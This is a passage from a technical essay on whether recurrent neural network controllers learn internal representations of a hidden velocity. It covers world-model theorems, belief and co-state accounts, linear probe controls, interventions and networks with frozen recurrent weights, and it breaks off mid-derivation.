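A tilted track shows why such a model can be necessary. The tilt adds a constant force d to every push. To hold the mass at zero, the controller has to keep pushing with −d while every reading is zero. A linear network with zero input computes h(t+1) = W h(t), and its output can stay at a constant nonzero value only if W has an eigenvalue of 1. The force follows the rule d(t+1) = d(t), which has the same eigenvalue. The network therefore has to contain a copy of the rule that generates the force.

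Ger and Barak's task has no lasting force. Once the mass rests at zero, the correct push is zero, so the network does not have to sustain any activity. Controller (a) succeeds with a W whose eigenvalues are all 0. The tilted-track argument applies to single networks with single goals, but it concerns persistent outside influences, not the mass's velocity. According to Virgo and colleagues, the version that Baltieri and colleagues analyse also requires the controller to observe the controlled system fully, and a network with partial-state feedback does not meet that requirement.

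### What changes when an agent has many goals

Richens and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the agent observes the state fully. The agent receives a goal as an extra input and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

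They extract this estimate by offering the agent a choice. Both options require it to return to the same state and take the same action there many times. The first option succeeds if the next state of interest follows at most r times, and the second if it follows more than r times. The agent's first action shows which option it has chosen. When r is small the second option is more likely to succeed, and when r is large the first is. A competent agent therefore switches when r is close to the typical number of successes, and the switching point reveals P. The error of the estimate is at most

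√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the bound is about 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one with δ = 0.5. Longer goals and better performance both require a more accurate model.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified form of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

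The theorem does not apply to a network that controls one mass for one purpose, because such a network does not observe the full state and has no goal input through which it could be offered a choice. Richens and colleagues write that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about unobserved variables to be equally flexible. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without any world model. Ger and Barak's network is not short-sighted in this sense, since its cost covers 50 steps, but it still has only one goal.

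With a single goal, the conclusion would be false. Controller (a) works with almost any mass, so an engineer cannot infer from its pushes how strongly a push changes the velocity. Controller (b) works only with a narrow range of masses, so an engineer who knows only that it works can infer the mass to within about a quarter. As in the theorem, better performance goes with a more accurate model, but here the requirement for accuracy comes from the controller's speed rather than its success.

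*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose actions at random, provided δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state produces the same observation, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive." Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually pass through all the necessary states. The agent's only informed decision is its first action, which selects the more likely of two goals.

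Such an agent's first choice reflects the transition probabilities, but the agent never tracks the current state of the environment. Even if the theorem covered the mass, it would concern how pushes change velocities and would not settle whether the network state follows the current velocity. Cifuentes adds that an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world if the goals referred to observations instead of true states, and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. Ger and Barak's cost includes such a penalty, because it counts the distance from the target at every step.

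### The belief, and the part of it that matters

The general theorems leave a more specific question: how much information about the present state does the best possible controller need? The standard answer is the *belief*, the probability distribution over the environment's present state given everything observed and done so far. After each action and new reading, a controller that knows the equations of the environment can update it by Bayes' rule:

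new belief in x′ ∝ P(reading | x′) × Σ P(x′ | x, action) × old belief in x

The sum over all possible previous states x (an integral if the states are continuous) predicts the environment's new state. The first factor then gives more weight to states that make the new reading likely, and a final division makes the probabilities add up to one. In Ger and Barak's task, the second reading narrows the belief to a single state.

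Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) explain in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* that the belief is widely used as a standard because it is a *sufficient statistic* for acting optimally. This means that the best achievable future reward depends on the history only through the belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next, whatever the controller does, so a controller gains nothing by telling them apart. The belief is also updated in the same way as a recurrent network's memory, since each new belief depends only on the old one, the last action and the new reading.

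The belief is enough to choose the correct push, but the controller may not need all of it. Suppose a second mass slides along another track, where the controller cannot affect it, and the cost does not depend on it. The belief includes its position and velocity, but the correct push never depends on them. Lambrechts and colleagues found a corresponding pattern in trained networks, whose states became more informative about the relevant parts of the belief and less informative about the irrelevant ones.

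Even for relevant variables, a controller often doesn't need the full distribution. With linear equations and a quadratic cost, the best push depends only on the average position and velocity under the belief. At the first step of Ger and Barak's task, the average velocity is 0, so the best push is the same as for a mass that is certainly at rest. Even with noisy readings, once the Kalman gain has levelled off, a network can store the gain in its weights, and its state needs to hold only the estimate.

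The network's memory must still keep what later actions will require. In a T-shaped maze where a sign at the entrance shows which way to turn at the end, the correct action in the corridor is the same whichever way the sign points. A network that kept only what the present action requires would lose the sign's information before reaching the junction.

### The co-state as an alternative account

In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) propose the *co-state* as a candidate for the part of the belief that a controller needs. The co-state is defined from the *value function* V(x), which is the lowest total cost that a controller can achieve from state x onwards. Along an optimal path, the co-state is the gradient of V, which gives the rate at which this cost changes with each state variable. They propose that the network state of a recurrent controller plays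 the role of the co-state.

The mass provides an exact example. For Ger and Barak's cost without a penalty on pushes, summed over a long horizon and including the present state, the standard equations for the best linear controller give

V = 2.618p² + 3.236pv + 2.618v²

and the best gains are k1 = 0.618 and k2 = 1.618. Starting from position 1 at rest, the total cost is 2.618, compared with 3 for the dead-beat rule, which is faster but pushes harder than this cost warrants. Leeftink and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of quadratic costs. With that convention, the co-state has the two components

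λp = 2.618p + 1.618v

λv = 1.618p + 2.618v

At position 1 with velocity 0, λv is 1.618, so a slightly higher velocity would increase the future cost, and the best push is −0.618. At position 1 with velocity −1, λv is −1, so a slightly higher velocity would reduce the future cost, and the best push is +1. The co-state and the best push differ between the two cases even though the position reading is the same.

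The account rests on Pontryagin's minimum principle, a set of conditions that any optimal path must satisfy. In continuous time, the best action at each moment minimizes the sum of the current cost and the co-state multiplied by the rate of change of the state. The action's effect on future cost enters this sum only through the co-state. Even when the environment is nonlinear, the co-state's equation is *affine* in the co-state, meaning that its rate of change is a matrix times the co-state plus a term that does not depend on the co-state. Leeftink and colleagues infer that a network whose update is affine in its own state can carry a linear transformation of the co-state. Ger and Barak's linear network meets this condition, but their tanh network does not.

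Pontryagin's equations fix the co-state at the end of the path, but a network running forwards in time does not have access to that final value. Leeftink and colleagues avoid the problem by using the co-state's equality with the value gradient at the present state, which holds along an optimal path. If the controller does not observe that state, it needs an estimate. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, Leeftink and colleagues show that the network state can take the form h = P x̂, where x̂ is the Kalman filter's estimate and P is the matrix that defines the value function.

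Leeftink and colleagues tested the account on the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified model of a nerve cell that oscillates when left alone. The controller had to bring it to rest while receiving only the voltage, so the model's second variable was hidden. They computed 500 optimal paths with their co-states and separately trained networks of 64 units by reinforcement learning, with ten runs for each of six types of recurrent cell. They then fitted a linear probe from the network state to the optimal co-state on 80 per cent of the paths and measured the share of variance it explained (R²) on the rest.

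A network that tracked only the physical state would also score well, because the co-state depends on the state. A linear fit from the true optimal state to the co-state reaches an R² of 0.870. Leeftink and colleagues recomputed this ceiling for the states that each trained network visited, and took a score clearly above it as evidence that the network represents the co-state. In a second set of runs, they added a *co-state loss*, which trains the network state to predict the gradient of a learned value function.

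| Cell | Reward only: co-state R² | Relative to ceiling | State R² | With co-state loss: co-state R² | Relative to ceiling | State R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.810 | 0.932 | +0.066 | 0.971 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.929 | 0.950 | +0.088 | 0.985 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.960 | 0.915 | +0.055 | 0.971 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.953 | 0.920 | +0.060 | 0.974 |
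| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.947 | 0.867 | +0.033 | 0.932 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.959 | 0.920 | +0.060 | 0.974 |

Four of the six cell types have affine updates; the widely used LSTM and GRU do not. Of the networks trained on reward alone, only those with S6 cells clearly exceeded the ceiling. For the other five types, the results don't favor the co-state over an ordinary estimate of the state. Three of those five have affine updates, so an affine update is not enough to produce a co-state representation.

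The co-state loss lifted every type except the LRU clearly above the ceiling. This shows that networks can represent the co-state, but it is weak evidence that they do so without being trained to, because the loss rewards a linear relation between the network state and a value gradient. The physical state also became easier to decode in five of the six types and slightly harder in the LRU.

Leeftink and colleagues also tested whether the co-state loss improves control. In CheetahRun, a simulated running task from which they removed the velocity readings, the loss raised the average return of a GRU network at all four strengths they tried, which ranged from 0.025 to 0.2. They then trained LSTM, GRU and S6 networks on two simulated humanoid robots, the Berkeley humanoid on rough terrain (52 observed values) and the Unitree H1 on flat ground (113). The loss raised the average return of all three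 networks on both robots, though only marginally for S6.

For comparison, they trained networks without recurrence that received the last eight observations. These reached returns of 24.1 on the Berkeley humanoid and 99.1 on the H1. A network that received only the current observation reached 77.9 on the H1. All the returns they plot for the recurrent networks on the H1 are above 99.1. These results support the co-state loss as a training method, but they do not show what a network represents without it, since an additional training signal can improve control for other reasons.

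Leeftink and colleagues describe the belief and co-state accounts as "nested rather than opposed". For the mass, the co-state even contains the velocity in full, because the two equations for λp and λv can be solved for it:

v = 0.618λv − 0.382λp

A linear probe for velocity would therefore work equally well on a network that stored position and velocity and on one that stored the co-state. The two accounts have different implications only where the value function ignores part of the state or depends on it in a more complicated way. For instance, the belief would include the second mass on its own track, but that mass's co-state would be zero.

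## What counts as a representation of velocity

The claim that a network represents velocity can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, the network's state contains a *trace*, a record of past positions from which an outsider could compute the velocity, whether or not the network uses it. In a stronger sense, the network has an *estimate in use*, so its push changes when the represented velocity changes. In the strongest sense, the network runs a *model* of the velocity, which adds the effect of each push to the estimate and so keeps it correct when the position readings stop.

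Each claim has its own test. To look for a trace, one can use a probe, a simple function that predicts velocity from the network state. To find out whether the output uses the estimate, we can remove or shift the part of the network state that varies with velocity and check whether the push changes. To test for a model, we can blank the input for a while or give the mass an unexpected push. In their main text, Ger and Barak rely on none of these tests. They infer the velocity representation from the stability of the coupled system, because no fixed rule based on position alone could produce that stability.

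### Decoding velocity from an untrained network

To fit a linear probe, an experimenter records the network state h and the true velocity at many moments, then finds the weights c that make cᵀh as close as possible to the velocity. The score is again R², computed on episodes left out of the fit. A high score shows that velocity can be estimated from the network state with a linear function, but it doesn't show that this is a result of training.

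The following derivation shows how easily a probe can succeed. It is a calculation for the linear network without noise, starting from zero activity, and not an experimental result. The network state is a sum over past readings, as the push was earlier:

h(t) = m y(t) + W m y(t−1) + W² m y(t−2) + …

A probe with weights c therefore gives these readings the weights cᵀm, cᵀWm, cᵀW²m and so on.

If W is random, the vectors m, Wm, W²m and so on all point in different directions. With 100 units and episodes of 50 steps, we can therefore choose a c that gives each reading any weight we want. Weights of 1 on the current reading, −1 on the previous one and 0 on all others give y(t) − y(t−1), the velocity one step ago. The exact velocity also depends on the last push, but that push is a fixed weighted sum of y(t−1) and earlier readings, so a slightly different c can include it. A linear probe can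 therefore recover the exact velocity from an untrained network.

But the probe needs large weights. With the weak initial weights that Ger and Barak use, m has a length of about 1 and Wm a length of about 0.1, so changing the previous position by one unit moves the network state by only 0.1. To recover the previous position at its original scale, c needs a length of about 10, and each further step into the past requires c to be another ten times longer. In a noise-free simulation nothing penalizes such large weights, and a least-squares fit will find them. The same holds approximately for tanh units, as long as their activities stay small.

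The same problem occurs in other kinds of network. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied a graph network (not a recurrent one) trained to assemble drug-like molecules. They used linear probes to recover eleven chemical properties from its internal vectors for 32,054 molecules. When they shuffled the labels, the probes did no better than chance, which ruled out memorization. They then repeated the analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture, and its scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property. For drug-likeness, the R² was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had changed something that the probes did not detect. The comparison used a single random initialization, but the differences are so small that using others is unlikely to change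 the conclusion.

### Controls for a velocity probe

Noise makes faint traces hard to read. If each recorded activity has independent noise with standard deviation s, the probe's prediction has noise with standard deviation s times the length of c. With s = 0.1, a probe of the untrained network can read the current position to within about 0.1, but the velocity only to within about 1, an error almost as large as the spread of starting velocities in Ger and Barak's episodes.

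A limit on the probe's weights works in a similar way. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty for the squared length of c. The experimenter must set this penalty relative to the typical size of the activities, because if the activities are ten times as large, the probe can extract the same information with weights a tenth as large. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes this idea further for language models by replacing a probe's accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to a receiver that has the representation. A probe that is hard to learn therefore scores worse. Probes of randomly initialized models are often surprisingly accurate, but on this measure those models differ greatly from trained ones.

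The most direct control is to fit the same probe to the same network before training and report the difference. The trained and untrained networks should receive the same recorded positions, because an untrained network controlling the mass can let it drift as far as position 100 within an episode. At such positions the tanh units saturate, and decoding fails for that reason rather than because the network lacks memory. If the untrained weights are lost, repeating the initialization can often restore them, as in *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations* (2026). That study also keeps all the data from one sequence in the same fold, so that the probe is never tested on a sequence it was partly trained on.

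*Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language models in training, uses two controls. One is a probe at training step 0, and the other is the same probe fitted to a matrix of random numbers the same size as the recorded activity. The score on the random matrix shows how well a probe with that many weights can do on features unrelated to the task. This second control is useful for a network of 100 units if the experimenter has recorded only a few episodes.

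Another control tests whether the probe could have learned other targets equally well. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) points out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. The paper therefore also trains the probe on arbitrary labels. In one example, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy but reached 71.2 per cent on the arbitrary labels, so only the 26-point difference is informative. For the mass, a suitable arbitrary target would be the position three steps ago or the sum of the last two positions. If a probe recovers these as easily as the velocity, the network has a general memory of its readings and nothing specific to velocity.

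A well-controlled mass causes a different problem, because its position can reveal its velocity. With the best full-state gains for Ger and Barak's cost, 0.618 and 1.618, the velocity after one step is

v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.618p(t) − 1.618v(t) = −0.618 [p(t) + v(t)] = −0.618p(t+1)

From then on, velocity is always −0.618 times position, so a probe can predict velocity perfectly even if the network state encodes only the current position. The experimenter therefore needs test data in which position and velocity vary independently, for instance because random pushes disturb the mass. A second probe that receives only the current reading is a useful baseline. If the network's memory contains velocity information, the first probe predicts velocity more accurately than the second.

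The first step of an episode can be used to check the whole procedure, because the network state then depends only on the first reading. The correct R² on new episodes depends on when that reading is taken. If it is the starting position, which Ger and Barak draw independently of the starting velocity, no probe can predict the velocity, and the R² should be about zero. A clearly positive score would then point to an error, such as activity carried over from the previous episode or recordings misaligned by one step. In Ger and Barak's equations for the coupled system, however, a network that starts from zero activity receives its first reading one step after the start, when the mass has already moved from p to p + v. This reading alone explains half the variance of the velocity, so the R² should be 0.5.

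A linear probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent either. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reports on gated recurrent networks that had to memorize and repeat a sequence. In one version of the task, linear probes decoded the stored sequence with accuracy 0.01 in the smallest networks and 0.99 in the largest. The smallest networks had also stored the sequence, but in a nonlinear form that only a purpose-built probe could decode.

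### Shifting the represented velocity

An intervention can show whether the output depends on what a probe finds. The experimenter compares network states at the same position but different velocities, calculates the average difference per unit of velocity, and adds it to the network state during an episode. The network still receives the same reading, but its state is now one that normally accompanies a faster mass. If the output uses the velocity estimate, the push should immediately change by −k2, where k2 is the velocity gain.

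In controller (a), the slow rule with one remembered reading, raising the represented velocity by 1 means lowering the remembered position by 1, which changes the push by −0.03. In controller (b), it means lowering the memory s by a quarter, which changes the push by −2. These changes in push are the two controllers' velocity gains. In the untrained network, if the mass is moving faster by 1, its previous position was lower by 1, so the shift is −Wm and the push changes by −zᵀWm. With random weights, this change is typically about 0.01 in size and as likely to be positive as negative, so the untrained network hardly uses the perfect trace of velocity it contains.

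This shift generally has a different direction from the probe's weights. A probe reads velocity by cancelling out everything else in the network state, so its weights also depend on what else the state contains. Shifting the state along those weights would change the represented position as well as the velocity.

If the experimenter sets the velocity estimate to zero at every step but leaves the position intact, the network becomes a position-only controller, and the mass should swing around the target with growing amplitude. The swings would grow by about 0.5 per cent per step in controller (a) and about 41 per cent in controller (b). An equally large disturbance in an unrelated direction should do much less harm. Without this comparison, a loss of control might only show that any interference disrupts the network.

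*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes an experiment of this type on agents that learned to navigate. The agents typically needed about 250 steps to converge on a solution, but only about 50 when they started with the network state of an agent that had already converged. The experimenters then replaced parts of the transplanted state with random values. Randomizing the directions that correlated most strongly with the task brought the time back to about 250 steps, while randomizing the uncorrelated directions did not affect performance. This shows that the agents used the information in the correlated directions, although randomizing whole groups of directions can also put a network into states it never reaches on its own. Small shifts avoid this problem and also make it possible to measure a gain.

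### Cutting the input and pushing the mass

An observer can keep estimating velocity after its readings stop. Its prediction terms alone keep the estimate exact, as long as the estimate was exact when the readings stopped and nothing disturbs the mass. A network that also tracks velocity without readings has a model of how pushes change the velocity and uses it to update its estimate.

Controller (b) fails this test, although its velocity estimate is exact during normal operation. Suppose it starts from position 1 at rest, as in the earlier run, and every reading from step 2 on is replaced with zero. Its next three velocity estimates are 4, −8 and 16, while the true velocities are 2, −6 and 10. The errors arise because a reading of zero normally means that the mass is at the target, and the controller's memory update works only if every reading is correct. Many trained networks probably have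 the same problem, since they have no input that distinguishes a missing reading from a reading of zero. It would be fairer to train the network with occasional gaps and a signal that marks them, or to replace each missing reading with the position implied by the network's own estimate.

Comparing an unexpected outside push with a push of the same size that the controller makes itself tests whether the controller uses information about its own pushes. Suppose an outside force changes the velocity by d between two readings. A push changes the position only after two steps, so the next reading does not yet show the effect, and every controller's estimate is wrong by d for at least one step. Controller (b) includes its own push in the estimate immediately and an outside push one step later. Controller (a), which only takes the difference between two readings, is one step late in both cases.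 A network that responds faster to its own pushes must be using information about them, together with at least an implicit rule for their effect on velocity. Controller (b) passes this test but fails the blanking test, so having such a rule does not guarantee that a network can maintain its estimate without input.

Recordings of undisturbed activity are a poor substitute for these tests. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues demonstrate this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024) with two networks that both add up an input signal over time. One holds the running total in a pattern of activity that sustains itself, because its recurrent weights have an eigenvalue of 1. The other passes the signal along a chain of activity patterns, and all the eigenvalues of its weights are 0. They then fitted a standard model to the activity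 of 5 per cent of the units in each network. Both fits were excellent, and both indicated a self-sustaining memory, which only one of the networks had. They conclude that researchers need to perturb the activity to validate such a mechanism. The same ambiguity would make it hard to tell whether a network maintains its estimate of a hidden velocity or only passes recent readings along.

### Networks whose recurrent weights are never trained

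If an untrained network already contains a trace of velocity, training the layers that read it may be enough for good control. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested this on a wide range of tasks with two types of recurrent unit. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes at each step how much of its old activity to keep. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) multiplies each component of its activity by a fixed complex number with an absolute value below 1, then adds the new input. The multiplication makes each component decay and rotate at its own rate. Wang and colleagues left all the weights of these units at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the network, which held between 30 and 53 per cent of the parameters, depending on the unit and the training algorithm.

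The continuous control tasks come from MuJoCo Playground, a set of simulated bodies with joints. The agents had to catch a ball in a cup, run, walk or reach for a target while receiving either positions or velocities, but not both. Each of the seven settings had ten training runs. The fully trained LRU reached an average return of 831.9 and the frozen LRU 791.8, or 95 per cent as much. The fully trained GRU averaged 842.8 and the frozen GRU 772.9, or 92 per cent as much.

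These averages combine tasks with very different results. In the running task with velocities hidden, freezing reduced the GRU's return from 900 to 680 and the LRU's from 838 to 770. In the ball-in-cup task with velocities hidden, the frozen GRU did about as well as the trained one (971 against 975). With positions hidden instead, freezing reduced the GRU's average return from 970 to 677, and the frozen GRU's runs varied widely.

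Results on POPGym, a memory benchmark, are easier to interpret because Wang and colleagues also trained agents without memory on it. Over 18 settings, the frozen LRU scored 0.464 on average and the trained one 0.458. The frozen GRU reached 88.7 per cent of the trained GRU's score. The memoryless agents averaged about zero. One task, Stateless CartPole, resembles the problem of the mass on a line. The agent must balance a pole on a moving cart and receives positions but no velocities. A second version adds noise to the readings.

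| Cart-pole task | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Hard | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Noisy, easy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Noisy, medium | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Noisy, hard | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

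Memory matters in this task, but training the recurrent weights adds little, except for the GRU at the hardest noise-free level. Noise did not give the trained networks a large advantage over those with random recurrent weights, so the random networks must have retained the earlier readings strongly enough to be usable.

Wang and colleagues also tested pure recall. An agent received one bit at the start of an episode and had to report it after a delay. The frozen LRU always succeeded at delays of up to 256 steps, the trained LRU at up to 512, and both versions of the GRU at up to 128. In four tasks with images as input, the frozen LRU scored higher than the trained one (0.694 against 0.624), while the frozen GRU scored slightly lower than the trained one (0.643 against 0.676).

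Where a frozen network scores higher than a trainable one, the trainable network probably trained badly, since it could always have kept its initial weights. In the image tasks, the frozen agents also trained with an initial learning rate six times as high.

A network whose recurrent weights are frozen can still learn a good deal about what to store and how to read it. A trained layer controls how the readings enter the recurrent units, and each recurrent layer is followed by a trained *mixer*, a small nonlinear layer that recombines the activities. In most tasks the agents had two recurrent layers, so the second stored features that the first mixer had learned to compute. When Wang and colleagues froze the mixers as well, the average POPGym score fell from 0.464 to 0.392 for the LRU and from 0.386 to 0.341 for the GRU.

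The study measured returns and did not examine what the networks represent. On cart-pole, agents without memory scored much worse, which is good evidence that the agents with memory use a velocity estimate or something that serves the same purpose. The MuJoCo results are harder to interpret because the study had no memoryless agent for comparison. None of the experiments blanked the input or disturbed the body, so they do not show whether any of the networks had a model that updates the velocity by itself. In the MuJoCo tasks, the agents did not receive their own previous actions as input. The training algorithm also varied each action at random, so the past readings did not determine the last action exactly, and any velocity estimate had to leave out part of that action's effect.

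Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen recurrent networks could not learn to count or accumulate evidence. These tasks require keeping a running total that changes only when a relevant event occurs, which is harder than remembering the last few positions.

For the mass on a line, a short derivation supports the main finding. Keep W at its weak random initial values and choose only the output weights z, so that zᵀm = −1/3 and zᵀWm = 8/27 and older readings have almost no weight. The push is then

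u(t) = −(1/3) y(t) + (8/27) y(t−1)

and the three eigenvalues of the coupled system that matter are all close to 2/3, so the mass settles quickly. No other linear rule based on the last two readings does better, because these eigenvalues always add up to 2. The required z has a length of about 3, compared with 1 at the start of training. Stabilizing the mass therefore does not strictly require any change to the recurrent weights. The drawback is again noise, since output weights of this length amplify any disturbance in the network state.

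### Why a simple linear memory can be enough

The success of linear units is surprising if the memory has to track the belief, because Bayes' rule, which updates the belief, is not linear. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) show that this difficulty disappears in an important special case. They consider an environment with finitely many states, so the belief is a list of probabilities. If the memory stores the logarithms of these probabilities, multiplying by the likelihood of a new reading becomes addition, which a linear network can perform.

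The remaining obstacle is the sum over previous states in Bayes' rule, because the logarithm of a sum is not linear in the logarithms of its terms. But if the environment is deterministic and no two states lead to the same next state, the sum has only one term. The update then merely moves the entries of the list to new places:

w(t) = P w(t−1) + log-likelihood of the reading at time t

Here w is the list of logarithms and P is a matrix that rearranges its entries. This is a linear recurrent network, and its state contains the entire belief. If the agent acts on the environment, P depends on the last action.

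The mass on a line fits this description if positions, velocities and pushes are whole numbers. For a given push u, (p, v) leads to (p + v, v + u), and no other state leads there. But the construction is inefficient. With 100 possible positions and 100 possible velocities, the list has 10,000 entries, whereas the observer in controller (b) needs only one number because it uses the linear equations of motion.

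Zhao and colleagues extend the result to environments that usually follow a deterministic rule but occasionally depart from it, with a probability proportional to a small number ε. Their filter shrinks the old list slightly at each step, so evidence from before a departure fades. In the long run, it misidentifies the current state with a probability of order ε log(1/ε), the same order as the best nonlinear filter. For environments that respond to actions, the proof assumes that every state has its own distribution of readings. A position sensor violates this assumption because two masses at the same place with different velocities produce the same readings. The version without actions requires only that different states eventually produce different readings, as they do for a coasting mass. The extension therefore doesn't cover hidden velocity under control, although the exact result for deterministic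 environments does.

Zhao and colleagues tested the filter in a small game in which an agent moves around a ring of 12 positions and receives noisy signals from four beacons. Each move has a 5 per cent chance of overshooting and a 5 per cent chance of falling short. They computed the filter's weights from the rules of the game and trained only the layers that choose actions. These agents learned quickly, and only agents using the exact belief did better. Agents that had to learn a linear memory from scratch did worse, even with 256 units instead of the filter's 12.

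This filter was designed for its environment, while the memories of Wang and colleagues were random. The theory therefore shows that a suitable linear memory exists, but not why a random one works. Luenberger's result that almost any system can act as an observer better explains this. In the earlier example, a single unit with a recurrent weight of 0.5 received the positions of a coasting mass. For any weight λ between 0 and 1, the velocity enters the unit's activity with a factor of size λ/(1 − λ)². With λ = 0.1, the factor is only about 0.12, which makes the velocity hard to read. With λ = 0.9 it is 90, but the activity takes dozens of steps to settle. With λ = 0.5 it is 2, and the activity settles within a few steps. A layer of 256 units with different decay rates is likely to include some that are both sensitive enough and fast enough, and the trained layers only have to learn to use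 those units.

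## How the velocity representation forms when the network learns by acting

Networks with frozen recurrent weights can control a body well once other layers learn to use their random memory. Ger and Barak instead trained every weight in their network. They started it with so little memory that its pushes depended almost entirely on the current position, so any use of velocity had to develop during training, where they could observe it.

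### The training procedure

The task and network are the ones introduced earlier, with 100 tanh units, 50-step episodes and random starting states. The input weights m and output weights z start as random vectors of length about 1. The initial recurrent strength g, which roughly equals the spectral radius of W, is 0.1.

After each batch of 100 episodes, plain gradient descent changes W, m and z by 0.01 times the gradient. If the gradient is longer than 1, the program first shortens it to length 1 (gradient clipping), so no single update can move the weights by more than 0.01 in total.

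*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) uses "policy gradient" for any method that improves a controller's parameters by gradient descent on the control cost. This includes Ger and Barak's direct gradients as well as gradients estimated from samples.

*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) proves that gradient descent reaches the best gains when the controller receives the full state, even if the gradient is estimated from simulated runs. When velocity is hidden, the network must also develop a memory.

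### Effective gain and the coupled system

Ger and Barak recorded the position, velocity and push at many moments during training and fitted the formula

push ≈ −k1 × position − k2 × velocity.

The fitted pair (k1, k2) is the network's *effective gain*. We can use it to plot a network of 100 units as a single point in the plane of gains, where control is stable inside the triangle derived earlier. The fit uses the true velocity, which the network does not observe.

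For a linear network, stability can also be calculated from the weights. The joint state of mass and network consists of x = (p, v) and h, and it changes as follows:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B zᵀh(t)

h(t+1) = m C A x(t) + W h(t)

The matrix P of the *coupled system* has the blocks A and Bzᵀ in its upper row and mCA and W in its lower row. The latest push does not appear in the network's input because a push takes two steps to change the position.

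The eigenvalues of P follow from a short argument. Suppose the position changes by the same factor λ at every step, so that p(t) = λᵗ. The velocity is the change in position, (λ − 1)λᵗ, and the push is the change in velocity, (λ − 1)²λᵗ. The network computes this push from its readings, with weight zᵀWᵏm on the reading from k steps ago. Dividing by λᵗ gives

(λ − 1)² = zᵀm + zᵀWm/λ + zᵀW²m/λ² + …

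This form holds if λ exceeds every eigenvalue of W in absolute value. Ger and Barak derive an equivalent condition from the determinant of P. Without memory, only zᵀm remains on the right-hand side, so the eigenvalues are the unstable pair 1 ± √(zᵀm).

### One memory variable and four overlaps

After training, the recurrent matrices had one large eigenvalue and many near zero. Ger and Barak therefore simplified the matrix to *rank one* in their analysis, W = **u****v**ᵀ, where **u** and **v** are columns of 100 weights, unrelated to the push u and the velocity v. They also held m fixed.

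A rank-one network has a single memory variable. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, write the state of such a network as a combination of m and **u**. In the control task, this becomes h(t) = y(t)m + s(t)**u**, where y is the reading and the number s is the memory. The memory and the push then obey

s(t+1) = σ_vm y(t) + σ_vu s(t)

u(t) = σ_zm y(t) + σ_zu s(t)

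The four coefficients are overlaps, each a product of two weight vectors:

- σ_vm = **v**ᵀm sets how strongly a reading enters the memory.
- σ_vu = **v**ᵀ**u** sets how much of the memory carries over to the next step.
- σ_zu = zᵀ**u** sets how strongly the memory affects the push.
- σ_zm = zᵀm sets how strongly the current reading affects the push.

The equation for the eigenvalues becomes

[(λ − 1)² − σ_zm] (λ − σ_vu) = σ_zu·σ_vm

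Multiplied out, it is the cubic on which Ger and Barak base their analysis:

λ³ − (2 + σ_vu)λ² + (1 + 2σ_vu − σ_zm)λ + (σ_vu·σ_zm − σ_vu − σ_zu·σ_vm) = 0

We can test this on the two controllers from earlier. Controller (a), which remembers one reading, has σ_vu = 0, σ_zm = −0.04 and σ_zu·σ_vm = 0.03, which gives λ³ − 2λ² + 1.04λ − 0.03 = 0, the same equation as before. Controller (b) has σ_zm = −3, σ_zu = 8, σ_vm = 1 and σ_vu = −2. All the lower terms cancel, leaving λ³ = 0, as expected for a controller that stops the mass completely within three steps.

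The *memory product*, σ_zu·σ_vm, couples the memory to the motion. If it is zero, the mass moves as it would under a position-only rule, whatever the memory contains. So a network has to both store the readings (σ_vm) and use them (σ_zu).

The effective gain follows from the dominant pair of eigenvalues, λ1 and its complex conjugate. A full-state rule with gains k1 and k2 produces this pair if

k1 = |1 − λ1|² and k2 = 2 − 2·Re(λ1),

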